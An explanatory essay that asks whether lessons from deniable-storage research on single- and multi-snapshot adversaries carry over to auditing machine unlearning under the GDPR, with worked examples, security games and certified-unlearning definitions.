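# Verifying machine unlearning by inspecting model weights more than once: what deniable storage research implies

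## Machine unlearning, model snapshots and the parties to an audit

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a machine learning model. Usually, a company does this because someone whose data it used to train the model asks for that data to be removed. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) also mentions other reasons, such as removing records that are out of date or that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

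Verifying that a model has unlearned something is a separate problem from making it unlearn. An auditor can query the model, as any user could, or inspect its weights, the numbers that make it up. An auditor with access to the weights can inspect them once, or return later and compare. This difference is basic to research on deniable storage, a branch of encryption that tries to hide the existence of data. A scheme that withstands an inspector who copies a disk once (a single-snapshot adversary) may fail against one who copies it at several moments and compares the copies (a multi-snapshot adversary). No published work appears to apply these two adversary models directly to unlearning, so the comparison is an analogy. It could fail to hold because a disk stores records and a model mostly does not.

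### What training leaves in the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. The training program starts with random weights. It runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it can take weeks for a large model.

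Developers save a model's weights at intervals, partly to protect against crashes, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Eventually the developer deploys one checkpoint, either by running it on its own servers for users to query or by publishing the file for anyone to download and run. A model published this way is called an open-weight model. "Snapshot" is a broader term than "checkpoint" and means a complete copy of a model's weights or a disk's contents at one moment.

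A database keeps each record in a particular place, so someone can delete a record and then search to check that it is gone. A model's weights have no separate place for each record. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL, the French data protection authority, calls the contribution of each piece of data to a neural network "diffuse" and notes that methods for tracing it are still a research topic. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can simply subtract a record after training. First, training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and it is hard to say how much of the result one record accounts for. Second, each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so a record used early in training alters the effect of every record after it.

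The influence can include personal information. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) quote an opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The board says personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when its designers never intended it to give out information about anyone. Graßhoff and colleagues also point out that a model may retain nothing about a particular person, because of its limited capacity or the random order of training. The list of training data is therefore not enough to establish what a model holds, and someone has to examine the model itself.

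CNIL mentions support vector machines as one exception to this diffuseness. They are an older kind of classifier whose parameters explicitly contain some of the training examples, so a developer can find the record there and remove it.

### The standard for a deletion

The forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the training data that stays. Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves randomness, this reference is a distribution of possible models rather than a single set of weights.

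Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as the retrained reference. Retraining does this by definition, but it requires the full training computation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Bourtoule and colleagues that requires less. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it.

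Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the resulting model is statistically close, within stated parameters, to a reference model trained without the forget set. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose main parameter is ε, where a smaller ε means a closer match.

Heuristic unlearning has no proved guarantee. A common example is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model perform worse on the forget set. Surveys often group certified and heuristic methods together as "approximate unlearning", but the distinction matters here because only certified methods give an auditor a proof to rely on.

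### Who wants what

Xue and colleagues name three roles in a check on unlearning: the data owner, the model provider and the auditor. Privacy research adds a fourth, an outsider who has copies of the weights but takes no part in the check.

The developer (Xue's "provider") wants an accurate model and low costs, and also wants to satisfy the law, or appear to. These aims conflict. Lin and colleagues observe that unlearning tends to lower a model's accuracy and so its commercial value, while users without privileged access cannot tell whether any unlearning has happened. They cite two companies, Everalbum and Clearview AI, that kept personal data after explicit requests to delete them. A developer's own test report offers little reassurance. Xue and colleagues cite work by Jeon and others in which the same model passed one test of unlearning and failed another, and they warn that a developer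 could publish only the result that suits it. An honest developer also benefits from outside checks, because without them others cannot distinguish its claims from those of a dishonest competitor.

The auditor may be a regulator, a firm acting for one, or in some settings the person who asked for the deletion. It wants a correct verdict without using too many resources. Xue and colleagues divide auditing methods into behavioural ones, which examine the model's responses to chosen inputs, and parametric ones, which examine the weights or figures derived from them. They consider parametric methods generally more reliable, but these often need access to the weights or the training process, and can take more resources to run.

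A person who asks for their data to be removed from a model wants its influence gone, and usually also wants nobody to find out that it was there. An audit can frustrate the second wish. A patient who asks a hospital to remove their record from a diagnostic model gains little if inspectors learn from the audit that the patient had the disease. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that any attack on a model, even one run for a good purpose, also risks exposing other people in the training data who made no request.

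The outsider wants to learn what data the developer deleted, or whom it was about. They may have downloaded both versions of a model from public releases, or stolen one of them. Graßhoff and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that access to a model both before and after unlearning can make it easier to infer that a record was in the training data, and sometimes to reconstruct the record. The risk applies to both exact and approximate unlearning methods. This is awkward for a regulator because the outsider and the auditor may hold identical files, though they differ in permission and in what they hope to find.

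### Why snapshots accumulate

Deletion requests arrive over time. Lin and colleagues report 3.2 million requests to Google between 2014 and 2019. That figure comes from the era of search-engine delisting, so it shows how many people will use such a right but is weak evidence of demand for unlearning. Requests are also spread very unevenly across organisations. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), national authorities collected answers on erasure from 764 organisations, most of which had received no requests in the previous two years.

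A developer with a steady flow of requests will want to handle them in batches, and CNIL accepts periodic retraining that covers several requests together. The legal deadline for responding to a request is one month, which can be extended by two more. If the developer cannot retrain in time, CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs until the next training run. Each round of retraining produces a new set of weights but does not delete the old set.

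Models also change because some developers train them continually on new data. Graßhoff and colleagues describe the result as a branching graph of models in which every version depends on its predecessors and so, implicitly, on all the data used to train them. A deletion request against one version then also concerns every version derived from it.

Once weights are public, the developer loses control of the old copies. CNIL asks developers to encourage recipients of earlier versions to delete or replace them, and there is little more anyone can do. Graßhoff and colleagues note that users have downloaded Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, more than a billion times, and they judge it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has a copy. Many of those users alter what they downloaded. CNIL's *AI* (2026), a notice about a tool for tracing the genealogy of open-weight models, explains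 that people fine-tune models on new data or merge them with others and then release them again, so one model can have many descendants.

Back-ups may be another important source of old copies. Half of the authorities that responded in the EDPB's exercise raised concerns about how organisations delete personal data from back-ups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for it. The board was writing about ordinary records, but much the same problem applies to a checkpoint on a back-up drive, which may contain a model from before the deletion.

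### What Article 17 asks, and who has looked

The legal reason for machine unlearning is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles a person to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts six grounds for invoking this right, including that the data are no longer necessary, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the processing was unlawful. It also counts five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims.

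CNIL considers that the right to erasure applies to a trained model that is not anonymous, meaning that someone could extract personal data from it. The extent of the right is disputed. In CNIL's example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. Graßhoff and colleagues cite the opposing view of the legal scholars Juliussen, Rui and Johansen that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17, because in their assessment no other method has a theoretically proven guarantee. CNIL adds that its position depends on the state of the art, so a refusal that is lawful now may become unlawful as methods improve.

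The need for audits comes from the GDPR's principle of accountability, not from Article 17, which does not mention them. Under that principle, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the EDPB recommends that organisations verify an erasure and keep the means to prove it. Fines for ignoring people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

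Regulators' work so far falls well short of inspecting weights. For generative models, CNIL recommends that the developer query the model with carefully selected prompts to check whether it has retained information about a person. The EDPB's exercise, which involved 32 authorities, relied mainly on a questionnaire, and none of the seven recurring problems it lists concerns a trained model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on the EU's behalf. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 as voluntary and "engagement-driven", with the aim of influencing products before launch. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) also refers to "engaging with" companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

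The clearest power to demand weights is in a different law, the EU's AI Act. Rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allow the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its weights, for an evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. On 24 August, its AI Office took the milder step of sending providers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers serve the AI Act's own obligations, which are separate from erasure under the GDPR.

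As of early December 2026, no public report has surfaced of any authority inspecting a model's weights even once to check an erasure. Regulators do not publish everything they do, so this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Still, the case for repeated inspection rests for now on research rather than on a record of practice.

### A model made of four numbers

For example, suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, each belonging to a different person, and training takes their average. The model then has a single weight, equal to 5.

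If the owner of the 8 asks for deletion, the forget set is 8, the retain set is 2, 4 and 6, and the retrained reference is the average of the retain set, 4. If the owners of the 2 and the 8 ask together, the retain set is 4 and 6, and the retrained reference is 5.

Someone who inspects this model's weight before a deletion, after it, or at both times sees only averages. For any such inspection, whether of four numbers or a billion weights, we can ask whether the model has forgotten the data and whether the inspection shows whose data it was.

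## How deniable storage treats one inspection and several

Encryption makes data unreadable without the key, but it doesn't hide that the data exist. An official who finds an encrypted disk can demand the key, and even strong encryption doesn't protect the data if the owner has to hand it over. In *Shufflecake*, Anzuoni and Gagliardoni (2023) cite laws in the United States, France and the United Kingdom that let prosecutors compel people to disclose their passwords, with harsh penalties for refusing. Officials elsewhere may use physical pressure.

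Anderson, Needham and Shamir proposed deniable storage in 1998 to protect data when a user is forced to hand over a key. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of the field by Chen, Liang and colleagues, divides the data on a disk into public data, which the user can safely reveal, and hidden data. Under pressure, the user gives up the key to the public data and denies that there is anything else. The denial is plausible if the inspector cannot disprove it, even with the disk and full knowledge of how the software works. The survey's examples of people who might need deniable storage include activists in Burma who carried records of human rights abuses on mobile devices through checkpoints.

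An inspector can defeat deniable storage without reading any hidden data. In *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (2008), Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues pointed out that proving the data exist is enough, and that strong evidence is sometimes enough too.

### What one snapshot of a TrueCrypt disk shows

The standard example is TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program released in 2004 and discontinued in 2014. Its successor, VeraCrypt, works in much the same way.

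TrueCrypt begins by filling the disk with random bytes. It then creates an encrypted volume, a section of storage that the operating system treats as a separate disk. The user chooses a password for this outer volume and puts decoy files in it, which should look worth encrypting but do no harm if someone reads them. These files take up only the beginning of the volume, and random bytes still fill the free space after them. The user can create a second volume, called the hidden volume, in that free space and give it a different password.

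The method works because good encryption produces output that nobody without the key can distinguish from random bytes. Suppose an inspector copies the disk and forces the user to give up the outer password. The inspector can now read the decoy files, but everything after them looks random. It could be the original random filling or an encrypted hidden volume, and the copy gives the inspector no reason to prefer either explanation.

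TrueCrypt also leaves the outer volume at its full nominal size. If it shrank the outer volume to make room for the hidden one, the new size would appear in records that the inspector can read with the outer password, and could reveal the hidden volume.

All this concerns the encrypted part of the disk, but an inspector who copies the whole computer gets more. Czeskis and colleagues studied what a single snapshot could reveal about a hidden volume, using TrueCrypt 5.1a on Windows Vista. Windows automatically created shortcuts to recently opened files, including those on the hidden volume, and each shortcut contained the serial number of the file's volume. An inspector could therefore find a serial number that matched none of the volumes the user had admitted to. When the researchers edited documents on a hidden volume, Microsoft Word saved recovery copies on the ordinary disk. Word later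 deleted these copies, but a free recovery tool restored most of them in full.

TrueCrypt 6.0 came out two months after the researchers sent its developers a draft. It let users hide an entire operating system, so that such traces would stay inside the hidden volume. The argument that one snapshot reveals nothing therefore holds for the encrypted volume, but not necessarily for the rest of the machine.

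### What a second snapshot adds

Now suppose border guards copy the disk when the user enters a country and again when the user leaves, and the user saves a file to the hidden volume in between. The guards compare the copies block by block (a block is the small, fixed-size unit in which a disk stores data). Some blocks in the supposedly free space contain different random-looking bytes in the second copy.

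The guards still cannot decrypt anything, but TrueCrypt never refreshes the random bytes that fill unused space, so a change there needs an explanation. In *DataLair*, Chakraborti, Chen and Sion (2018) trace the weakness to access patterns, the record of which parts of the disk the user reads and writes. TrueCrypt hides the data's contents and existence but does not try to hide where the user has written.

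Such a change can be innocent, because saving and then deleting an ordinary file also alters bytes in free space. Chen and colleagues argue that large changes to free space are hard to explain this way when the public data has not changed substantially. How much change the explanation can plausibly cover depends on how disks change in normal use, which researchers can measure.

A single inspection may give the inspector several snapshots. Anzuoni and Gagliardoni explain that when a computer overwrites data on a solid-state drive, the drive often leaves the old content in place and only marks it as unused. Someone who seizes the drive once may then recover several versions of the same data. A backup drive with old checkpoints could have the same effect in an inspection of a model.

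Anzuoni and Gagliardoni doubt that traces of old data would often amount to proof in court. They know of no public case in which a multi-snapshot attack led to a conviction, and they cite cases in which TrueCrypt was enough for a suspect to be acquitted. Their point about courts is fair, but a secret police force may act on much less than proof and is unlikely to publish its methods. Their paper introduced Shufflecake, a deniable storage tool for Linux that is still under development. The tool's website announced a major new version in June 2026 and states that Shufflecake does not currently protect against a multi-snapshot adversary. Defences exist, notably write-only ORAM, a storage scheme that hides which logical data each write concerned, but they make a disk much slower.

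### Defining the adversary

Researchers call the inspector the adversary and classify adversaries by what they can see, starting with how many snapshots of the storage they get. Chen and colleagues give customs officers and hotel staff with regular access as examples of multi-snapshot adversaries, and add that authorities may repeatedly inspect servers in a data centre.

How often the snapshots are taken also matters. Czeskis and colleagues distinguish border guards, who copy a disk whenever its owner crosses the border, from secret police, who break into the owner's flat every day to copy it. They argue that if the snapshots are close enough together, it becomes obvious that hidden files exist, whatever the owner says.

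Continuous observation is at the far end of this scale. Fredrickson, Barker and Long (2021), in *A Multiple Snapshot Attack on Deniable Storage Systems*, define it as the ability to watch every write to the device or take a snapshot after each one. They expect this would usually require malware on the user's machine.

Zhou, Pang and Tan designed a storage system to withstand an adversary who inspects the disk more than once. When the user was idle, the software made dummy updates by rewriting random blocks. When the user updated a hidden file, the software moved each of the file's blocks to a random new position. Because every block on the disk was equally likely to receive the new data, they argued that real updates looked exactly like dummy ones, and they called the system perfectly secure.

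In *Traffic Analysis Attacks on a Continuously-Observable Steganographic File System*, Troncoso, Diaz and colleagues (2007) showed that moving a file to random positions does not hide it from someone who watches the store continuously. Suppose an update moves a file from blocks 1, 2 and 3 to blocks 34, 345 and 127. The new positions are random, but the next update has to start from them, so an observer sees the same three blocks change close together on two occasions. Random rewriting would very rarely produce this. For a four-block file in a half-full store of 10,000 blocks, the researchers calculate that an update almost always finishes within 29 writes. By their formula, the chance that 29 random writes would touch all four blocks is less than four in a billion. For files of several blocks, two updates were enough to reveal the file. Zhou and colleagues had been right that each new position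 was random, but they had not considered how one update was related to the next.

Chen and colleagues add a trace-oriented adversary, who sees snapshots and the operation trace, the ordered list of reads and writes that produced them. A trace can contain information that snapshots lack. If a program changes a block and then restores it, snapshots from before and after are identical, but the trace contains both writes. Such an adversary could exist in practice because the controller inside a solid-state drive handles every write and keeps its own records, which an inspector may be able to extract. The closest equivalent for a model would be the records of its training run.

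The formal definition covers only writes because reading a disk is assumed to leave no trace. Anzuoni and Gagliardoni question whether this is true of modern drives, which might store copies of recently read data in undocumented memory.

### What the adversary is assumed not to do

Most of the research also relies on three assumptions, which Chen and colleagues spell out. The adversary is rational, meaning it gives up once it cannot prove that more data exist. It cannot inspect the computer's memory while the machine is running, and it cannot plant code on it. The last two assumptions limit the problem to what is on the disk.

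The assumption that the interrogator is rational is the most contentious, since one who acts on suspicion alone can keep going whatever the disk shows. On their website, Shufflecake's developers discuss the objection that hidden volumes make matters worse, because a torturer can never be sure of having found the last one. They answer that this depends on the user's situation, and that deniability can help a defendant in a country where the prosecution has to prove its case, or someone who values the secret more than their own life.

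In other respects, researchers assume a capable adversary. It knows how the storage software works, but not how many passwords there are. It can obtain the passwords to the public data and run password-cracking programs and forensic tools on its copy.

### The deniability game

Blass, Mayberry and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Robust Hidden Volumes using Write-Only Oblivious RAM*, proposed the first security definitions for hidden volumes, and others have since refined them. They take the form of a game, which is a common way to define security in cryptography. One player is the adversary. The other, the challenger, runs the storage software. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the game goes as follows:

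1. The challenger sets up a disk with one key for public data and another for hidden data, and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The challenger picks a secret bit *b*, either 0 or 1, at random.
3. The adversary writes two lists of disk operations. Both lists contain the same public operations. List 0 may also contain some extra public operations, and list 1 may contain hidden ones.
4. The challenger carries out list *b* and gives the adversary a snapshot of the disk.
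5. The players repeat steps 3 and 4 for *r* rounds, with the same secret bit throughout.
6. The adversary guesses *b*.

An adversary who guesses at random will be right half the time, so the measure of success is how far the adversary's chance of being right differs from one half:

advantage = | Pr(guess = *b*) − ½ |

The software is secure if this advantage is negligible for every adversary with realistic computing power. "Negligible" means that as the keys get longer, the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in their length.

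The extra public operations in list 0 represent the user's cover story. If the adversary cannot tell which list the challenger carried out, a user who wrote hidden data can claim to have made those public changes instead. With TrueCrypt there are no extra operations, so the user has to claim to have performed only the operations that both lists share.

The lists need the same public part because the adversary has the public key. If list 0 saved a holiday photo to the public volume and list 1 saved a tax return there, the adversary could decrypt the volume, see which file it held and win every time, whether or not the software concealed the hidden data.

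The security definition lets the adversary choose what the user does, a power no border guard has, so that security must hold for every pattern of use, including the one that is easiest to detect. Otherwise a proof would apply only to users whose habits matched the designers' assumptions.

With *r* = 1, the game represents a single-snapshot adversary, against which TrueCrypt does well. For example, if both lists save a photo to the public volume and list 1 also saves a hidden file, the snapshot shows the photo followed by random-looking bytes in either case. The adversary can only guess which list was used, so its advantage is negligible.

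TrueCrypt fails when *r* = 2. In the first round, the adversary makes both lists save only one photo and keeps the snapshot. In the second round, both lists save another photo, and list 1 also saves a hidden file. The adversary compares the snapshots and concludes that *b* is 1 if free space has changed beyond the blocks that the new photo occupies, and 0 otherwise. The adversary is right every time, which gives an advantage of ½, the highest possible.

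### Snapshots matter more than activity

Anzuoni and Gagliardoni use a variant in which the secret bit determines whether the disk has an additional hidden volume, and the adversary decides after each round whether to take a snapshot. They show that if the adversary may take only one snapshot, a game with many rounds is equivalent to a game with one round. The adversary learns nothing before the snapshot, so it could have submitted all the earlier operations as a single list, and the snapshot can't show any later operations. A disk can therefore pass a single inspection after years of hidden use, though one hidden write may be enough to make it fail the second of two inspections.

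Other variants make the adversary stronger. Chakraborti and colleagues let it supply the disk in any state and have it guess after every round. The software fails if the adversary can do non-negligibly better than chance in any round. They also cap the ratio of hidden to public writes, because their system needs enough public writes to conceal the hidden ones among them.

In *INVISILINE*, Pinjala, Carbunar and colleagues set the harder goal of hiding that a deniable system is in use at all, since finding such software on a computer is a reason for suspicion even without evidence of hidden data. In their game, the challenger either runs the deniable system and writes both public and hidden data, or runs ordinary Linux disk encryption and writes only the public data, and the adversary has to work out which. The adversary cannot take snapshots while the user is logged in, so the game covers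 the disk and not the running computer.

Under these definitions, a scheme either keeps the adversary's advantage negligible or fails. *A Framework for the Analysis of Mix-Based Steganographic File Systems* (Diaz, Troncoso and Preneel, 2008) instead treats deniability as a matter of degree and defines probabilistic measures of it for an adversary who monitors changes to stored files. This is closer to a real inspection, where the changes may be suspicious without being conclusive.

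### A multi-snapshot attack in practice

Researchers had written about multi-snapshot attacks for years when, in 2021, Fredrickson and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first working one. They attacked Artifice, which turns hidden data into random-looking blocks and spreads them evenly across a disk's free space. Artifice stores extra copies because the ordinary operating system treats the blocks as free space and will overwrite some of them.

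The attacker can look for this even spreading. An ordinary file system tends to put a file's data in neighbouring blocks, so changes between two snapshots often come in runs. Fredrickson and colleagues compare the snapshots and mark each block 1 if it has changed and 0 if it has not. The record 0100111010, for example, contains two isolated changes and one run of three. Ordinary use produces many long runs, while randomly scattered writes produce mostly isolated changes.

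A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. If hidden writes land at random on a fraction *p* of the free blocks, the chance that a changed block is isolated, with both neighbours unchanged, is about (1 − *p*)². The researchers simulated disks with 100 GB of free space and had Artifice store each block of hidden data six times. A 250 MB hidden volume then takes up 1.5 GB, or 1.5% of the free space, so about 97% of its changes would be isolated. For a 1.25 GB volume, about 86% would be.

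To find out what normal changes look like, the researchers took 53 snapshots of a 1 TB solid-state drive over several months. The drive was the main disk of a desktop computer running Ubuntu Linux with the ext4 file system. Comparing consecutive snapshots gave them 52 records of changes, too few to train a classifier, so they used these records to generate artificial ones. Each simulated disk had 25 GB of ordinary changes, with run lengths drawn from the real data. Some also had the scattered changes of an Artifice volume. The 25 GB represents a careful user who does plenty of ordinary work between inspections to disguise changes to the hidden volume.

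The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and it used only one feature: the proportion of runs that were a single block long. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulated disks, half of them with a hidden volume, and tested it on 2,500 others, of which 5% had one. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times and averaged the results:

| Size of hidden volume | Hidden volumes detected (recall) | Clean disks wrongly flagged (false positives) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
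|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MB | 68.0% | 0.4% | 91.1% |
| 500 MB | 93.7% | 0.4% | 93.4% |
| 750 MB | 99.9% | 0.3% | 94.2% |
| 1 GB | 100% | 0.4% | 93.5% |
| 1.25 GB | 100% | 0.4% | 93.9% |

The cover changes helped hide only small volumes. About a third of the 250 MB volumes, which were one hundredth the size of the ordinary changes around them, escaped detection. Almost none escaped when the volumes were three hundredths the size of those changes.

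Artifice's designers could respond by writing hidden blocks in pairs, which would defeat a classifier that only counts isolated changes. Fredrickson and colleagues note that the inspector could then count runs of two, and so on. In the end, the designers would have to imitate the whole pattern of an ordinary file system without knowing which features the inspector measures. More simply, users could reinstall the operating system or wipe the disk between inspections. This would give every block an innocent reason to have changed, though an inspector may find the reinstall or wipe suspicious.

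The results support the claim that two snapshots can expose a hidden volume even when the user has provided a lot of cover, but they are weaker evidence of how well the attack would work at a real border. The simulated disks all derive from one person's computer and one file system, so the false positive rate measures how often that computer's normal behaviour looks odd. Other people's software and habits may look odd more often. The researchers expect the attack to carry over to other file systems because none in wide use scatters its writes at random. This is a good reason to think hidden volumes would still stand out, but weaker evidence of how many innocent users would stand out too. The researchers also believe the attack applies to most existing deniable systems, although they tested only Artifice.

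### How often an alarm is right

More than nine in ten alarms in the table were correct, but this precision depends on the share of test disks that had a hidden volume, which was 5%. Suppose an inspector checks 100,000 disks, and 5,000 of them have hidden volumes large enough for the classifier to catch every time. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the inspector also flags 380 of the 95,000 clean disks. That makes 5,380 alarms, of which 93% are correct.

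Hidden volumes are probably much rarer than this among ordinary travellers. If only 0.1% of 100,000 disks have one, the classifier catches all 100 but also flags about 400 of the 99,900 clean disks. Only one alarm in five is then correct, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed. For 250 MB volumes, which it catches 68% of the time, the proportion of correct alarms falls to about one in seven.

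The result is also sensitive to the false positive rate, the figure that the single-computer data leave most uncertain. If the true rate were 2% rather than 0.4%, about one alarm in twenty would be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%. Testing the same people again might not help much. Fredrickson and colleagues attribute the false alarms to clean disks that naturally have an unusual number of isolated changes, so a person whose disk triggers a false alarm once may well trigger another the next time.

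Similarly, when an auditor tests models for failed unlearning, how strongly a positive result suggests a failure depends on both the quality of the test and how many developers fail to carry out the deletions they report.

### Who the adversary is in an unlearning audit

In deniable storage, the person with the secret also controls the disk, and the inspector is the opponent. Under the definitions above, a scheme therefore succeeds if the inspector learns nothing.

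A user of deniable storage both controls the data and is protected by deniability, but in unlearning these roles belong to different people. The developer controls the weights, and the audit fails if a dishonest developer can plausibly deny keeping the forget set's influence. Plausible deniability protects the person who asked for the deletion, because nobody can then show that their data were ever in the model.

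In machine unlearning, the inspector could be an auditor, who may be honest, or an outsider with the same files. If a second snapshot makes a model more revealing, it could help both. Deniable storage research doesn't have to weigh the benefit of helping an auditor against the risk of helping an outsider, because its inspector is always the adversary.

The burden of proof also differs. Deniable storage research assumes a rational adversary, so an inspector who finds nothing gives up, and uncertainty favours the storage user. But under the GDPR's accountability principle, an inconclusive inspection need not favour the developer.

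A hidden volume is safe from a single inspection because the inspector lacks a key, but a model's weights normally have no encrypted part and no free space that should stay the same. Retraining can change almost every weight for innocent reasons, so a change between two checkpoints is not suspicious in the way that a change in TrueCrypt's free space is. An inspector would first need to know how models normally change, much as Fredrickson and colleagues needed months of snapshots to learn how a disk normally changes.

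| | Deniable storage | Unlearning audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the disk or the weights | The user | The developer |
| Who inspects | The adversary | An auditor, who may be honest, and possibly an outsider with the same files |
| Which claim is in doubt | The user's claim that there are no hidden data | The developer's claim that the forget set's influence is gone |
| Whose secret needs protection | The user's | That of the person whose data the developer was asked to delete |
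| Who benefits if the snapshots reveal nothing | The user | The person who asked for deletion, but also a developer who did not carry it out |
| Who has to prove their case | The inspector | Under the GDPR, the developer |

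## What it means for a model to have forgotten, at one moment and over time

The retrained reference is a single weight for the model made of four numbers, but for a neural network it is a distribution of possible models, so researchers define forgetting with probabilities. They compare how likely each possible model is after unlearning with how likely it would be after training without the forget set.

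### Exact and certified unlearning

Let D be the full training data, F the forget set and A the training algorithm. A(D) is then the model that training on D produces, which varies from run to run. An unlearning algorithm U takes this model, the data and the forget set, and produces a new model. It is exact if, for every D and F,

U(A(D), D, F) has the same distribution as A(D without F).

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, take this definition from Ginart and colleagues (2019). Importantly, the definition requires whoever chooses F to do so independently of the trained model.

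Certified unlearning tolerates a small difference between the two distributions. Let X be the unlearned model and Y the reference. The guarantee holds with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(X in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(Y in S) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with X and Y swapped. S can stand for any test result, for instance all the models that make an unusually small error on one person's record. The factor e^ε limits how much more often the unlearned model can give that result than the reference does, and δ is a small extra probability that covers rare exceptions. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

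Definitions of unlearning differ in the reference model Y they use. Often Y is a model retrained on only the retain set. Sekhari and colleagues instead train a model on the retain set and then run the unlearning algorithm on it with an empty request, so that Y contains the same kind of random noise as the unlearned model.

### Reading ε as a number

If a test is positive for 10% of reference models, it can be positive for at most 16.5% of unlearned models when ε = 0.5 and δ is negligible, because e^0.5 is about 1.65.

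ε also limits what an inspector can learn. Suppose the inspector initially thinks it equally likely that the model learned a person's record and then unlearned it, or that it never had the record. The last column gives the highest confidence in either possibility that inspecting the model could justify, again ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Confidence can rise from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
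| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses ε = 0.5 for its main experiments and sets δ to one divided by the number of training records, or about 1 in 279,000. An ε of 5 is a very weak guarantee, though a model may leak much less than that guarantee permits.

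Developers usually obtain this kind of guarantee by adding random noise. Suppose the developer of the four-number model publishes the average, 5, plus a random number from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak) with an average size of 2. If the owner of the 8 asks for deletion, the reference is 4 plus noise from the same distribution. The two curves are centered one unit apart, and their heights differ by at most a factor of e^0.5 at any point. The developer therefore meets the standard of ε = 0.5 for this deletion without changing the model. The noise adds an average error of 2 to an answer of 5, but with more records each person moves the average less, so less noise is enough. A training algorithm that protects every record in this way from the start is differentially private.

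### Both definitions assume a single snapshot

Exact and certified unlearning both compare the model after deletion with a single reference. The model from before deletion is only an input to the unlearning algorithm. In terms of the deniability game, both definitions cover one round, and neither limits what someone could learn from having the models from before and after deletion.

In the four-number model, the weight goes from 5 to 4 after the owner of the 8 leaves. This exactly matches the retrained reference, so the unlearning is perfect by definition. But an inspector who saw both weights, and knows that four records became three, can recover the deleted number by calculating 4 × 5 − 3 × 4 = 8. Experiments are needed to measure how much real models leak in this way.

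Some researchers assume that an attacker cannot use the earlier snapshot. Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare models from before and after a deletion, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. Benarroch and colleagues require the developer to withdraw the old model when it publishes the new one, because someone could reconstruct deleted data by comparing the two. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw an old model, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

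### The argument that weights cannot define unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make a more basic objection. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Under the definitions they criticise, a model has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced its weights.
2. Different training data can lead to the same weights.
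3. The same weights can therefore come from training with the record and from training without it, so one model would count as having unlearned the record and as not having unlearned it.
4. Weights alone therefore cannot define unlearning. Only the algorithm that produced them can, so the algorithm is what an auditor has to check.

The second premise is plausible because each step of ordinary training depends on an average over a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for standard training methods, such matches exist at any level of precision an auditor might set, short of a perfect match, though they note that the proof does not show what the matching datasets look like. They also report very close matches in experiments on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

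They extend the argument from the final weights to the whole series of checkpoints. If each training step has more than one possible explanation, so does the sequence. They conclude that no sequence of checkpoints alone can establish that a developer unlearned correctly. If they are right, an auditor can't solve the problem just by taking more snapshots.

Certified unlearning has the same problem, in their view. The proof applies to an algorithm, so the auditor still needs evidence that the developer ran that algorithm. They suggest that cryptographic proofs of computation might eventually provide that evidence.

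### Deleting the 2 and the 8

The four-number model tests this argument. If the owners of the 2 and the 8 both ask for deletion, the correct weight is still 5. A developer who deletes both records and retrains gets the same model as one who ignores the requests, and an auditor who inspects either model ten times will see 5 each time. The second premise is therefore true here, although nobody arranged for it to be.

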